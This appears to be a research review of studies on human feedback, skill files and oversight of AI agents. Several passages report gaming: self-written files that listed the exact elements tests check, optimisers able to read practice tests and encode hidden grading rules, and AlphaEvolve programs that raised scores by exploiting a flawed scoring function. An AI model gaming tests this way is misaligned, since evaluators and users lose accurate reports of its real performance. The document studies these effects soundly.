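With these automated comments, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73% of AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition math problems. It solved 47%, or eight fewer problems, when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Both figures are higher than ordinary accuracy would be, because the procedure keeps every right answer and retries only the wrong ones. The olympiad study used different tasks and models, so these results don't show how a human tutor would have compared. But they make it likely that much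 of the tutors' success came from having the solutions.

Even so, every solver stopped improving before it had fixed all the errors the comments should have let it fix. Most of the progress came in the first two to four rounds. On AIME, the best models ended 15 to 25 percentage points below the accuracy that full use of the comments would have given, and on the science questions of GPQA, 3 to 8 points below. The solvers included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, which reasons at length before it answers.

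Jiang and colleagues then had another model, o4-mini, sort the problems that the two Claude versions never solved. In 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task and the version, the comments were clear and correct but the solver had failed to act on them. Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels in a sample. On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to the same one or two options even after being told these were wrong, although crossing off each rejected option would eventually have left the right one.

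The cause remains unknown. Solvers were no more resistant to the comments when they had been more confident in their first answer, when the topic was familiar, or when the problem had more steps. Different models got stuck on different questions. Drawing 25 new answers at a time and discarding those already known to be wrong helped, but did not close the gap. The researchers call the effect resistance, but some of it may be inability. When the task was to multiply ordinary numbers by the rules of base 16, no model exceeded 20% accuracy after ten rounds of comments. A person can also fail at an unfamiliar procedure that has just been explained, without resisting the explanation.

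The model that receives a human comment therefore limits how much the comment can help. The self-repair results are consistent with this, since GPT-4 could not fix nine programs, including several introductory ones that two people had each tried to explain.

### Models that check their own answers

Research in 2023 and 2024 mostly found that models could not correct their own answers on reasoning tasks when simply asked to look again, and that reviewing answers without outside signals could lower accuracy. If models could correct themselves this way, much human commenting would be unnecessary.

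Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and on review it fixes 10% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. It fixes four answers and spoils six, so its score falls to 58. To improve its score, it has to recognise which of its answers are wrong, and a more accurate model has more right answers to spoil. A person can remove that difficulty by telling the model which answers are wrong, even without knowing the correct ones. Saying where the error is can help further, according to the survey of earlier work in *AhaPro* (2026).

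Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the test on newer models and found that the result depends on the task. One task was to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula was true. As with a sudoku, a solution is much easier to check than to find. Three of their results show the range, with figures given as percentages of all questions.

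| Model and task | Right at first | Fixed | Spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, logical formulas | 34.6 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 65.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert-level multiple choice | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 |

All five models improved on the formulas, and none made more than 2.1% of its answers worse. On a broad reasoning benchmark, the gains were larger in the parts where answers were easier to check. When there is no clear test of correctness, a model can change its answer simply because it was asked to look again. In a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

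Stav and colleagues compared each reviewed answer with a single first answer, not with an equal number of fresh attempts, so the extra computation may explain part of the gain. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from the generation-verification gap.

The strongest models have less to gain from a separate review. Gemini 3 Pro went from 97% to 100% on the formulas and from 80.9% to 82.3% on open-ended reasoning questions. Stav and colleagues suggest that such models may already correct themselves while reasoning towards their first answer. Developers can also train models to correct themselves, and *AhaPro* describes a method called SCoRe that uses reinforcement learning over several attempts. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that longer self-correction goes with lower accuracy in small models, including those trained to reason. This is only a correlation, and harder questions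 may cause both the length and the errors.

Reasoning models can therefore now do part of what human comments used to do, mainly where they can check their own answers. On expert-level questions, a model that lacks the needed knowledge still has little to check its answer against.

### Whether the human margin is shrinking

As models improve, people should find fewer errors that the models would have missed. Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *HealthBench* (2025), a collection of health conversations with rubrics that physicians wrote for grading replies. They used the same rubrics to grade replies from models and from other physicians. Some of these physicians wrote their replies from scratch, and others tried to improve replies by OpenAI's models. The revised replies scored higher than the originals when the models dated from September 2024, but not when they dated from April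 2025. Physicians who wrote from scratch scored lower than either group of models.

In this case the human advantage disappeared within about seven months. The comparison is fairer than the tutoring experiments in one respect, because the physicians had the same conversation as the model and no answer sheet. But the rubrics reward completeness and clear communication along with accuracy, and physicians don't usually write long chat replies. An expert could remove a dangerous error from a reply and barely raise its score if the rest of the rubric concerned other things. The result also doesn't cover a doctor who has examined the patient and knows something the conversation leaves out.

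Users often know such things about their own requests. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected 1,000 complaints and corrections from real conversations. They used a model to filter out matters of personal taste, such as a late request for a vegan recipe. They then had two models revise each criticised answer, once with the user's comment and once without. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the problem in 70% of cases without the comment and 89% with it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 26% and 53%.

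The comment raised the score of Gemini, the stronger model, by fewer percentage points than Qwen's. But with the comment, Gemini solved about 72% of the problems it had failed to solve alone, while Qwen solved only 37% of its own. A stronger model needs comments less often and makes better use of them, as GPT-4 did with its tutors.

These figures probably overstate the benefit. A judge model assessed whether each revision addressed the user's comment, which favours the revision written with the comment in view. Its verdicts also agreed poorly with human ones on a sample of these real cases, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge was more reliable in a second experiment, where agreement was 0.81. In that experiment, a model planted errors in good answers, such as a reversed cause and effect, and wrote the comments itself. With these comments, Gemini's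 success rate rose from 86% to 96% and Qwen's from 43% to 78%. This confirms that correct comments help, but the model could write correct comments because it had planted the errors.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge often fails to recognize when a user's comment has led to a fix, which may be why other studies missed the benefit. They took the real cases in which only the revision made with the user's comment had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better. It chose the fixed one in 34% of Gemini Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's, with ties counting as failures. The grading of the real cases is too noisy to rely on these percentages alone, but on the planted errors the judge also failed to choose the fixed version in 45% of Gemini Flash's cases. If a judge overlooks the same errors as the model it grades, its ratings will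 show little benefit from a person pointing them out.

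## Experiments with instructions written in advance

An hour an expert spends writing a skill file may help with hundreds of tasks, because the file can be used for every task of its kind, unlike a comment on one failed answer.

A skill file is a folder with a main document, and it may also hold scripts and reference material. The main document contains a name, a short description and the instructions. The agent receives only the name and description at first, and opens the rest if it judges the file useful. Good instructions may therefore have no effect if the description is poor.

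### Files written by people and by the agents themselves

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such files help on 87 tasks from eight fields, including natural science, finance and cybersecurity. It tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model as an agent. Each combination attempted each task three times without skill files and three times with human-written ones, and fixed tests determined whether each attempt passed. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

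In one task, the agent had to analyse hedge funds' holdings using the reports the funds file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. No attempt passed without a skill file, but 68.5% passed with one that explained where to find the reports online, how to read them and how to compare two quarters. Across all tasks, the files helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6). Li and colleagues suggest that models already know more of the procedures in the last two fields from training.

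A combination that already passes most tasks has less room to improve. Li and colleagues therefore also report the normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that the files achieved:

normalised gain = (pass rate with files − pass rate without) / (100% − pass rate without)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's Codex harness, rose from 46.8% to 66.5%. It gained 19.7 of a possible 53.2 points, a normalised gain of 37%. GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, gained more points, rising from 32.7% to 58.4%, but its normalised gain was almost the same, at 38%. The average normalised gain was 25.5%.

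These results come from favorable conditions. The reviewers rejected tasks on which skill files made no measurable difference, and the files they chose averaged 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for publicly shared skill files in general. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained only 0.7 points on average, while tasks with short or medium-length instructions gained about 20.

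Li and colleagues also had three of the combinations write their own skill files. One session of the agent studied the task and wrote the files, following Anthropic's standard instructions. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those files.

| Harness and model | Pass rate without files | With self-written files | With human-written files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
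| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse with the self-written files than with no files. The researchers examined the records of a dozen attempts, chosen mostly for their extreme results, and found three causes.

- **Unread files.** In ten of the attempts with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or even mentioned the files.
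- **Lost work.** In the Claude Code runs, writing the files and solving the task took place within a single attempt. On a task to export a 3D scene, the agent produced and checked a correct export while preparing its skill file. It saved the export only in a temporary folder, because its instructions at that stage were not to solve the task. The attempt ended before it had finished writing the file.
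- **Confident mistakes.** For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the agent wrote that the coordinates were in millimetres and included a script that converted them. The solving session ran the script without question, and the mass came out wrong by a factor of 1,000. The human-written file warned against assuming millimetres.

Even the last example is not clear-cut, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too. Only confident mistakes relate to the quality of the advice. An unread file explains why an agent didn't improve, but it shouldn't lower the pass rate, so the drops of more than 11 points with Codex and Gemini CLI remain partly unexplained.

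Self-written files occasionally gave the best results. In the clearest case, the agent had written its file inside the environment where the tests would run. The file listed the exact page elements that the tests would check, so it supplied answers rather than general advice.

### Grading rules inside the human-written files

Li and colleagues tried to keep answers out of the human-written files. Contributors had to draw on public files or their own earlier experience, and an automatic check rejected files that contained expected outputs or filenames from the task. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, still found three tasks whose files revealed rules that the tests enforced but the task description left out.

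One task was to calculate an earthquake's distance from the edge of a tectonic plate. The tests accepted only answers within 0.01 km of a reference value, which depended on a particular map projection (a way of flattening the globe) that only the skill file named. Zhang and Long ran the tests on three answers for the same earthquake. The tests rejected the great-circle distance of 3,553 km and the 4,153 km from another common projection, and accepted the 3,878 km from the named projection.

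The second task was to produce a spreadsheet with formulas. The tests read only the stored results of the formulas, and the skill file contained advice to recalculate the sheet before saving. Of two workbooks with identical formulas, the one with stored results passed all six tests and the other passed three. In the third task, on flood risk, only the skill file defined what counted as a flood.

These three tasks gained 68.4 points on average. They make up 4% of the 1,531 pairings of a task with a model and harness that Zhang and Long analysed, but 17% of the summed gain. Without them the mean gain falls from 17.6 to 15.3 points. (The starting figure differs from the 16.6 that Li and colleagues report because the two analyses cover partly different runs.)

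The 17% doesn't measure how much of the benefit is spurious. The three files also contained ordinary advice, and recalculating a spreadsheet before saving it is good practice anyway. But the audit was not exhaustive, and the two tasks with the next-largest gains still need checking. Zhang and Long did examine the hedge fund task and found no hidden rule. Separating the effect of the advice from the effect of disclosing hidden rules would require adding the missing rules to the task descriptions and rerunning both conditions. Zhang and Long have published revised descriptions for this purpose.

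A file that states a hidden requirement, such as the company's rule about medians, is still useful at work. But a model that knew the requirement could have written it down just as well, so these tasks are poor evidence that people write better instructions than models do.

Li and colleagues found lower pass rates with skill files on 13 tasks, and thought some files had led agents to use needlessly elaborate methods. Zhang and Long's audit found statistically significant gains on 30 of the 83 tasks they could analyse and no significant losses. But with at most three attempts per condition, their test could reliably detect only losses of more than about 24 to 30 percentage points on a task.

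### Not knowing and not being able

An instruction can fix a failure only if the agent can do the work once it knows what to do. The agents in the earthquake task could already calculate distances and mainly needed to be told which projection to use. But the agent that had to plan a team event in Trainee-Bench kept making calculation errors whatever clues it received.

Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge or Calculator?*, separated these two kinds of failure in finance. Their benchmark covers building investment portfolios, managing risk and analysing company accounts. Across eight models, human-written skill packages raised the average score by 16.2 points, from 36.6 to 52.8 out of 100. Files that the agents wrote for themselves added 0.5 points, which is within the margin of error. The scores include partial credit, so they are not pass rates. The overall result still resembles that of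 SkillsBench, but without the large losses from self-written files.

The packages contained both written procedures and working software, such as a program that finds the best portfolio under given constraints. Bek and colleagues then supplied each part separately. The written procedures alone added 5.6 points. The software alone added 19.5 points, which was more than the full package added.

In pilot runs, models often described a calculation correctly but copied its inputs badly. A portfolio calculation may need a table of 900 numbers describing how 30 shares move together. When a model retyped the table, the last few digits changed, which changed the portfolio it identified as best. Advice can do little to prevent these copying errors, but a script that reads the original table eliminates them. The packages improved performance by 47 points on finding the best portfolio without constraints.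 They brought no improvement on extracting standard figures from company filings, because the agents already had a tool for looking them up.

Most of the human advantage in this study therefore came from software. The agents that wrote their own files produced only documents, so the fairest comparison is with the human-written documents alone, which narrows the gap from 16 points to about 5. Even that gap may overstate the human advantage, because the benchmark's developers wrote the skill packages specifically for it and knew what its tasks required.

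### Files revised against test results

A person who writes instructions for a colleague usually watches someone use them and then corrects them. Neither of these two studies tested and corrected its self-written files this way, and adding that step changes the result considerably.

*SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a practice version of each task, with different data. Four copies of the agent try the practice task using different strategies. The main agent compares the attempts that passed with those that failed, writes a skill file based on the differences, and has a separate session check it for details that fit only the practice data. Four fresh agents then use the file, and the main agent revises it based on what went wrong.

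On 83 of the SkillsBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 29.9% of attempts without instruction files and 43.6% with human-written ones. It passed 48.2% with the first version of the automatically written files and 56.9% with the revised version. It passed only 33.9% with files from another automatic method, which used the same practice tasks but graded its trial runs with further model sessions instead of the tests. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the tests may not explain the whole difference.

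Some revisions corrected the same faults that had spoiled the earlier self-written files. On a planning task, the first version contained correct instructions, but agents didn't open it and every attempt failed. After the main agent rewrote only the description, all five attempts passed. On a task to remove authors' names from papers, the first version described the right approach but lacked a necessary script. Adding the script raised the pass rate from 20% to 100%.

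Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, developed this approach further. Their optimising agent starts with a file containing only generic advice and repeats six steps:

1. It reads the record of earlier versions and their scores.
2. It runs the current version on the practice tasks and looks for the actions that caused failures.
3. It writes one or two revised versions. For each, it states what should improve and what result would prove the revision wrong.
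4. It has each version scored on a set of validation tasks.
5. It sends each version to a reviewer, a separate model session that doesn't see the optimiser's reasoning. The reviewer rejects versions that change nothing important or that agents never opened.
6. It picks the version to continue from, or stops. It may write at most four revised versions per skill file.

For example, one task was to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files. In the practice run, single parts came out correctly but combined parts were in the wrong place. The optimiser traced this to how the agent grouped the parts and calculated their positions, and it added a script that did both correctly. All five test attempts then passed, whereas none had passed with the generic file.

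The instructions for these six steps are also a skill file, and the optimiser can revise them by the same procedure. In one revision, it tightened the rule for choosing between versions by requiring a new version that tied with the old one to show progress on the failure it was meant to fix.

With the model GPT-6 Luna in the Codex harness, Skill∞ reached a pass rate of 60.7%, compared with 56.4% with human-written files and 45.5% with no files. Without the revised instructions for optimising, it reached 55.9%, about the same as the human-written files. Skill∞ also outperformed human-written files with a different model (66.5% against 61.2%) and a different harness (56.9% against 53.3%).

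The optimised files led by 4.3 points overall, but results varied widely between fields. Human-written files scored higher in cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%), natural science (67.1% against 57.1%) and finance (37.8% against 26.7%). On the five mathematics tasks, the optimised files scored 92% and the human-written files 40%. Without those five tasks, the overall lead would be about 1.3 points.

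The comparison is also uneven, because the optimiser had information that the human writers lacked. The writers gave general advice without seeing how agents scored with it on these tasks. The optimiser had the scores and full records of its practice runs, and it could read the practice tasks' tests and reference solutions. A fair comparison would let the writers revise their files with the same records, which nobody in these studies tried.

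The practice tasks also closely resemble the test tasks. Tao and colleagues used the practice set from SkillEvolver, which has new data for each task but keeps the test format and the shape of the output. An optimiser that reads the practice tests could therefore discover a rule such as the one about stored spreadsheet results and put it in the file. Tao and colleagues don't state where the validation tasks came from, so it is less clear how closely those resemble the test tasks. At least one kind of task, exporting the parts of a 3D scene, also seems to have been among those the optimiser used to improve its own instructions.

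One failure shows how much this resemblance can matter. In a form-filling task described by Zhang and colleagues, the practice version used a medical form and the test used a small claims court form. The automatic file included the advice to leave a field empty if the case description didn't mention it. This works for the medical form, but the court form has boxes that must be ticked "no". The agent passed all four attempts without the file and none of five with it.

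The optimised files therefore show that a model can write better instructions than a person's general ones when it can practise on similar tasks with reliable tests. This is useful because many jobs repeat, and Zhang and colleagues spent only about $4 per task. But people wrote the original tests that the practice versions were modelled on, and without such tests the optimiser has nothing reliable to learn from.

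The test results seem to matter more than the rewriting. In *FreeEvolve* (2026), a model revised a skill file for improving other skill files. The version it wrote using the results of completed runs beat the original by 6.9 points on average. In every environment tested, that version also beat one the model rewrote without seeing any results. This fits the theoretical point that a model reworking its own output adds no outside information.

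Automatic prompt optimisation applied the same idea before skill files existed. In this approach, a program searches for better wording of the instructions in a model's prompt. Tao and colleagues trace it from early methods, which selected among instructions that a model proposed or evolved new prompts from existing ones, to later methods that adjust whole systems of connected model calls. With skill files, the search also covers scripts and reference material. The finance study suggests that scripts may matter most where the model knows the method but cannot carry it out reliably.

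### Files for whole code repositories

General instructions have a much weaker effect on everyday programming. Many software projects now include a file for coding agents, often named AGENTS.md, that describes how the code is organised, which tools to use and how to run the tests. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) studied 138 programming tasks from 12 projects whose developers had added such a file. Four coding agents attempted each task once without the file, once with the developers' file and once with a file the agent had generated itself.

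The developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4 points. This was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). If the files had no effect, a difference at least that large would still appear about one time in five. The model-written files lowered the rate by 2 points, which was not significant either. The developers' files did about 4 points better than the model-written ones, a significant difference (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence, because it was one of four comparisons and much of the developers' gain came from Qwen3-30B-Coder, the weakest of the four agents, which improved from 45.7% to 53.6% with their files. Claude Code fell from 73.2% to 70.3%.

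The agents did follow the instructions. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, and costs rose by up to 23% on average. But the overviews of the code didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner. Using a stronger model to write the instruction files for a weaker agent didn't reliably help.

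The smaller effect is unsurprising. Li and colleagues selected tasks for which specialised instructions were likely to help, and software engineering was still among the fields that gained least. An AGENTS.md file covers a whole project and may contain nothing about the particular bug being fixed. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model rewrite the task descriptions in a detailed standard format, which may have reduced the file's value further.

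Much of the content was also redundant. When the researchers deleted the projects' other documentation and tested three of the agents again, the model-written files raised success by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. A model can apparently summarise a project well enough to replace missing documentation, but when the documentation is there, the agent can read it directly. The developers' advantage in the original test probably came from details they had not written down anywhere else.

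## Trials of people working with AI agents

Someone who reviews an agent's work can respond to the mistakes it makes, unlike someone who writes instructions in advance. Since 2025, several trials have tested this kind of review on whole tasks, such as translating a web page or shopping online. These trials are closer to everyday use than the experiments on single failed programs, but they have weaker controls, and in one of them a language model played the user.

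### Freelancers comment on paid jobs

Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers, announced in November 2025 that help from people raised the job completion rates of AI agents by up to 70%. The figure comes from Upwork's *Human+Agent Productivity Index*, and *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The study used 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. All were simple, fixed-price jobs, and nine in ten were priced between $10 and $200. According to VentureBeat, such jobs make up less than 6% of the value of work on the platform.

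For each job, an experienced freelancer wrote 5 to 20 pass-or-fail criteria. An agent attempted the job, and a freelancer marked the result against each criterion and explained what was wrong. The agent then tried again with these comments. A job counted as complete only if the work met every criterion labelled critical or important. Each round of comments took an average of about 20 minutes.

| Model | First attempt | After one round of comments | Gain in points | Relative gain | Normalised gain |
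|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 11.5 | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 12.4 | 63% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 14.0 | 71% | 17% |

The 70% in the announcement is a relative gain. GPT-5 completed 14 more jobs per hundred, which is 71% of the 19.6 it had completed at first. Claude gained nearly as many points, but its relative gain was less than half as large because it started twice as high. Claude had the highest normalised gain, which accounts for these different starting points.

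Results for single fields vary a lot between models:

| Field (number of jobs) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data science and analytics (14) | 64% → 93% | 57% → 57% | 50% → 57% |
| Engineering and architecture (91) | 56% → 60% | 33% → 56% | 30% → 51% |
| Sales and marketing (59) | 32% → 47% | 17% → 31% | 7% → 24% |
| Accounting and consulting (51) | 31% → 42% | 15% → 24% | 21% → 31% |
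| Translation (12) | 17% → 33% | 25% → 42% | 8% → 17% |

With human comments, Claude's completion rate on data science rose from 64% to 93%, or from nine to 13 of the 14 jobs. On the same jobs, GPT-5 completed one more after the comments and Gemini completed no more. In engineering, by contrast, Claude gained least. The table therefore doesn't show which kinds of work benefit most from human comments.

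A more serious problem, which Yi and colleagues acknowledge, is that no agent had a second attempt without comments. If all jobs were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a plain retry would succeed as often as a first attempt, about 20% of the time for GPT-5 and Gemini and 40% for Claude. The retries with comments succeeded 19%, 18% and 23% of the time. Jobs differ in difficulty, and the ones an agent has failed are harder than average, so plain retries would have done worse than this. Still, retrying alone could account for a good part of the gain.

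The commenters also knew how the work would be graded, because the freelancers who wrote the criteria also scored the results and gave the feedback. Some criteria would have been hard to guess. One client wanted a 500-word medical blog post and promised to supply the topic later. The criteria for this job include a particular title about the causes of obesity and several mentions of a Dr. Lalezari. Unless the client's attachment contained these details, an agent could not have known them, but a commenter could pass them on. It is unclear how often this happened, because the algorithm in the paper gives the agent the criteria from the start, while the description of the agents says they start with only the job, its attachments and earlier attempts.

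A model given the same criteria could also have marked the work and written comments, but the study didn't try this. Two of the five sample jobs on Upwork's page involve collecting information from websites, but the agents had no web access, and no comment could have fixed that.

Brief comments may still be worth paying for. Yi and colleagues calculate the job value above which a more expensive method pays off as

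V* = (c_H − c_L) / (s_H − s_L)

where c is the cost and s the success rate, with H for the more expensive method and L for the cheaper one. Suppose a 20-minute review costs $10. If it raises the completion rate by 14 points, it pays for itself on jobs worth more than $71. If a free retry would have produced half of that gain, the threshold doubles to $143, which would rule out many of the jobs in the study.

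Upwork has a commercial interest in these results because it earns money when clients hire people and is building a system, Uma, to divide work between freelancers and agents. Its chief financial officer has said that fears about AI lowered the company's valuation. The paper's claims are more cautious than the publicity, and its listed limitations include the missing retry.

### A language model in the user's place

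Magentic-UI is an interface from Microsoft for supervising agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. The user can edit the agents' plan before they start, take over the browser, and answer questions when the agents get stuck. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested it on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that each have one right answer and often require several tools. One question requires calculating the check digit that a database's ID number for an order of fungi would have if it were an ISBN.

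The agents ran on GPT-4o, and a second language model simulated the user. This model commented on the plan, helped when the agents asked, and gave an answer if they finished without one.

- Without a user, the agents answered 30.3% of the questions correctly.
- With a simulated user that ran on o4-mini, a stronger model with no extra information, they reached 42.6%.
- With a simulated user that ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for solving each question, they reached 51.9%.

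The agents asked the o4-mini user for help in only 4.3% of tasks and the informed user in 10%. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that even light human feedback has potential. But these percentages exclude comments on the plan and the 18% of tasks in which the informed user supplied the final answer. The human-written plans often contained that answer. The researchers instructed the simulated user to give only indirect guidance, but it revealed the answer in 6% of the tasks that the agents answered themselves. If every answer supplied or revealed turned a failure into a success, these answers could account for the whole gain of 21.6 points. Their true share is probably smaller, because the agents would have answered some of those questions correctly anyway.

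No person took part in this experiment, so it is better evidence about automation than about human feedback. Accuracy rose by 12 points with ordinary AI feedback from the o4-mini user, but this feedback may have added little beyond what a stronger model would achieve by doing the work itself. When o4-mini ran the agents without any user, they scored 42.5% on GAIA's test questions, almost the same as with o4-mini as an adviser, although the two sets of questions differ. The informed user did better with a weaker model because it had a person's written plan. A person had to solve the question once, but did not have to be present while the agents worked on it.

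Mozannar and colleagues consider their result a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any time, not only when asked. This assumes real users notice when something has gone wrong.

### When people step in

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 real users as each carried out 20 web tasks with an agent. The researchers set half of the tasks and the participants chose the rest. The 400 recorded sessions make up a dataset called CowCorpus. The participants' involvement was usually light. They carried out an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps themselves on the set tasks, and 0.9 of 7.0 on the tasks they chose.

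Some interventions corrected mistakes, for instance when the agent chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product. Others added a preference, as when people who had asked for toothpaste thought to name a brand only after seeing what the agent was doing. People also took over when the agent couldn't handle a drop-down menu or a captcha. Better models should need less help with mistakes and menus, but they should still need people to tell them about preferences left out of the original request.

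People also differed in when and how often they intervened. Some hardly ever did, while others stepped in often and shared the work throughout. A third group made short corrections early and then handed control back. A fourth stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves. A trial's result may therefore depend on who takes part as well as the quality of their advice.

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a user would step in, so that an agent could ask for input only at those moments. They report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4%. These are percentage points, unlike Upwork's 70%, and the models started from a very low level. Gemma 27B, for instance, rose from 23.9% to 85.3%. But a program that always predicted no intervention would also score 85.3%, because people stepped in at only about one step in seven. On F1, a measure from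 0 to 1 that is high only when a model catches most interventions and raises few false alarms, the trained Gemma scored 0.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.29 without any special training, so both still predict interventions poorly.

In a follow-up trial, 16 people used an agent with such a predictor and rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier users had rated the version without it. The trial did not measure whether the agent completed more tasks correctly.

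### Errors that reviewers miss

People can correct only the errors they notice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 people.

In the first study, participants could edit the plan and steer the agent while it worked. One task was to find out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, in six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. Participants were doing three tasks at once, as many said they would in practice.

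The second study compared ways of summarising an agent's finished run. Participants spotted wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two designs were tested on different tasks, so part of the difference may come from the tasks. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's procedure looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not whether the agent carried them out properly.

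For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the record. Participants had about five minutes per task to judge answers by an agent running on GPT-5, half of which were wrong. They judged 73% of the answers correctly with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display, but the study was too small for this difference to be meaningful. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they missed an error, their average confidence was higher with the new display (4.8 out of 7) than with the ordinary record (3.6).

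With the ordinary record, reviewers accepted 92% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones. If an agent is right 40% of the time, about 57% of the answers that such a reviewer accepts will be right, which is an improvement but still leaves more than 40% wrong. The researchers chose tasks that could not be settled from a single screenshot, so people may do better on easier ones. Upwork's reviewers had a simpler job, because each criterion was supposed to take no more than a minute or two to check.

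These findings are consistent with a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 106 experimental studies of people working with AI systems. On average, a person and an AI system together did worse than the better of the two did alone. Suppose a person alone is right 70% of the time, a model alone 80% and the pair 75%. The person does better with the model's help, but the model does better without the person. A trial that compares the pair with only one of the two may not show this.

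UpBench compared agents that received human comments only with agents that did not. Freelancers working without these agents had already completed all 322 jobs to the clients' satisfaction, whereas the best agent completed about half of them after comments. The standards differed, because the agents were judged against written criteria and a client may accept work that misses one. Even so, the freelancers were more reliable without the agents, so the reasons to combine people and agents on these jobs are cost and speed. Mozannar and colleagues argue that agents differ from the AI systems in older studies because they work for longer and take actions of their own. People therefore have more opportunities to correct mistakes, but also more work to check.

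### What people do when models find the proofs

In mathematics, models can now do much of the work that once needed an expert's hints. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro five open problems in Banach space theory, the study of certain, often infinite-dimensional spaces in which every vector has a length. The model found the proofs without a mathematician suggesting lemmas or methods.

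People contributed before and after the search. Mathematicians chose the five problems because a solution would matter to the field. Kevin Beanland, who proposed two of them, had asked a special case of one online in 2016. Acuaviva and Acuaviva then checked the proofs and rewrote them. Four were essentially correct, although the model sometimes credited a theorem to the wrong source or called a step immediate when it needed an argument. The fifth, about 50 pages long in its final form, had the right structure and most of the details, but the authors had to reorganise it and complete parts that the model had only sketched. The model also found a second, quite different proof for one problem, but the authors left it out of the paper because they had not yet checked it thoroughly enough.

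Acuaviva and Acuaviva also automated the choice of problems. Agents worked through 1,433 papers that contained phrases such as "we do not know", picked questions that looked approachable and tried to answer them. People had reviewed 41 of the results, of which 31 passed and 10 failed. Another 228 claimed solutions and counterexamples were still awaiting review, and the researchers describe checking as one of the main bottlenecks. The reviewed results are not a random sample, so their failure rate of about a quarter is only a rough guide to how many of the other claims would fail. The questions agents pick this way are also often small points left open in a paper, and people still chose the field and decided which results to examine.

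When a program can score each attempt, people have to decide what it should reward. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, repeatedly has language models modify a program and builds on the versions that score best. The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and the scoring function. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, observed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with it over three months. The mathematicians often discovered what they needed to specify only after seeing early results. Some programs raised their score without solving the problem, for example by returning an unexpected type of data that the scoring function mishandled. Users then had to recognise the trick and change the function. DeepMind has automated part of this work, with one assistant that drafts the setup and another that looks for known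 tricks.

People also bring the problems to the models. Scientific American describes two papers that appeared on the same day, proved the same result and credited GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. One author from each paper had heard the open question earlier that month at the Simons Institute, a research centre for theoretical computer science.

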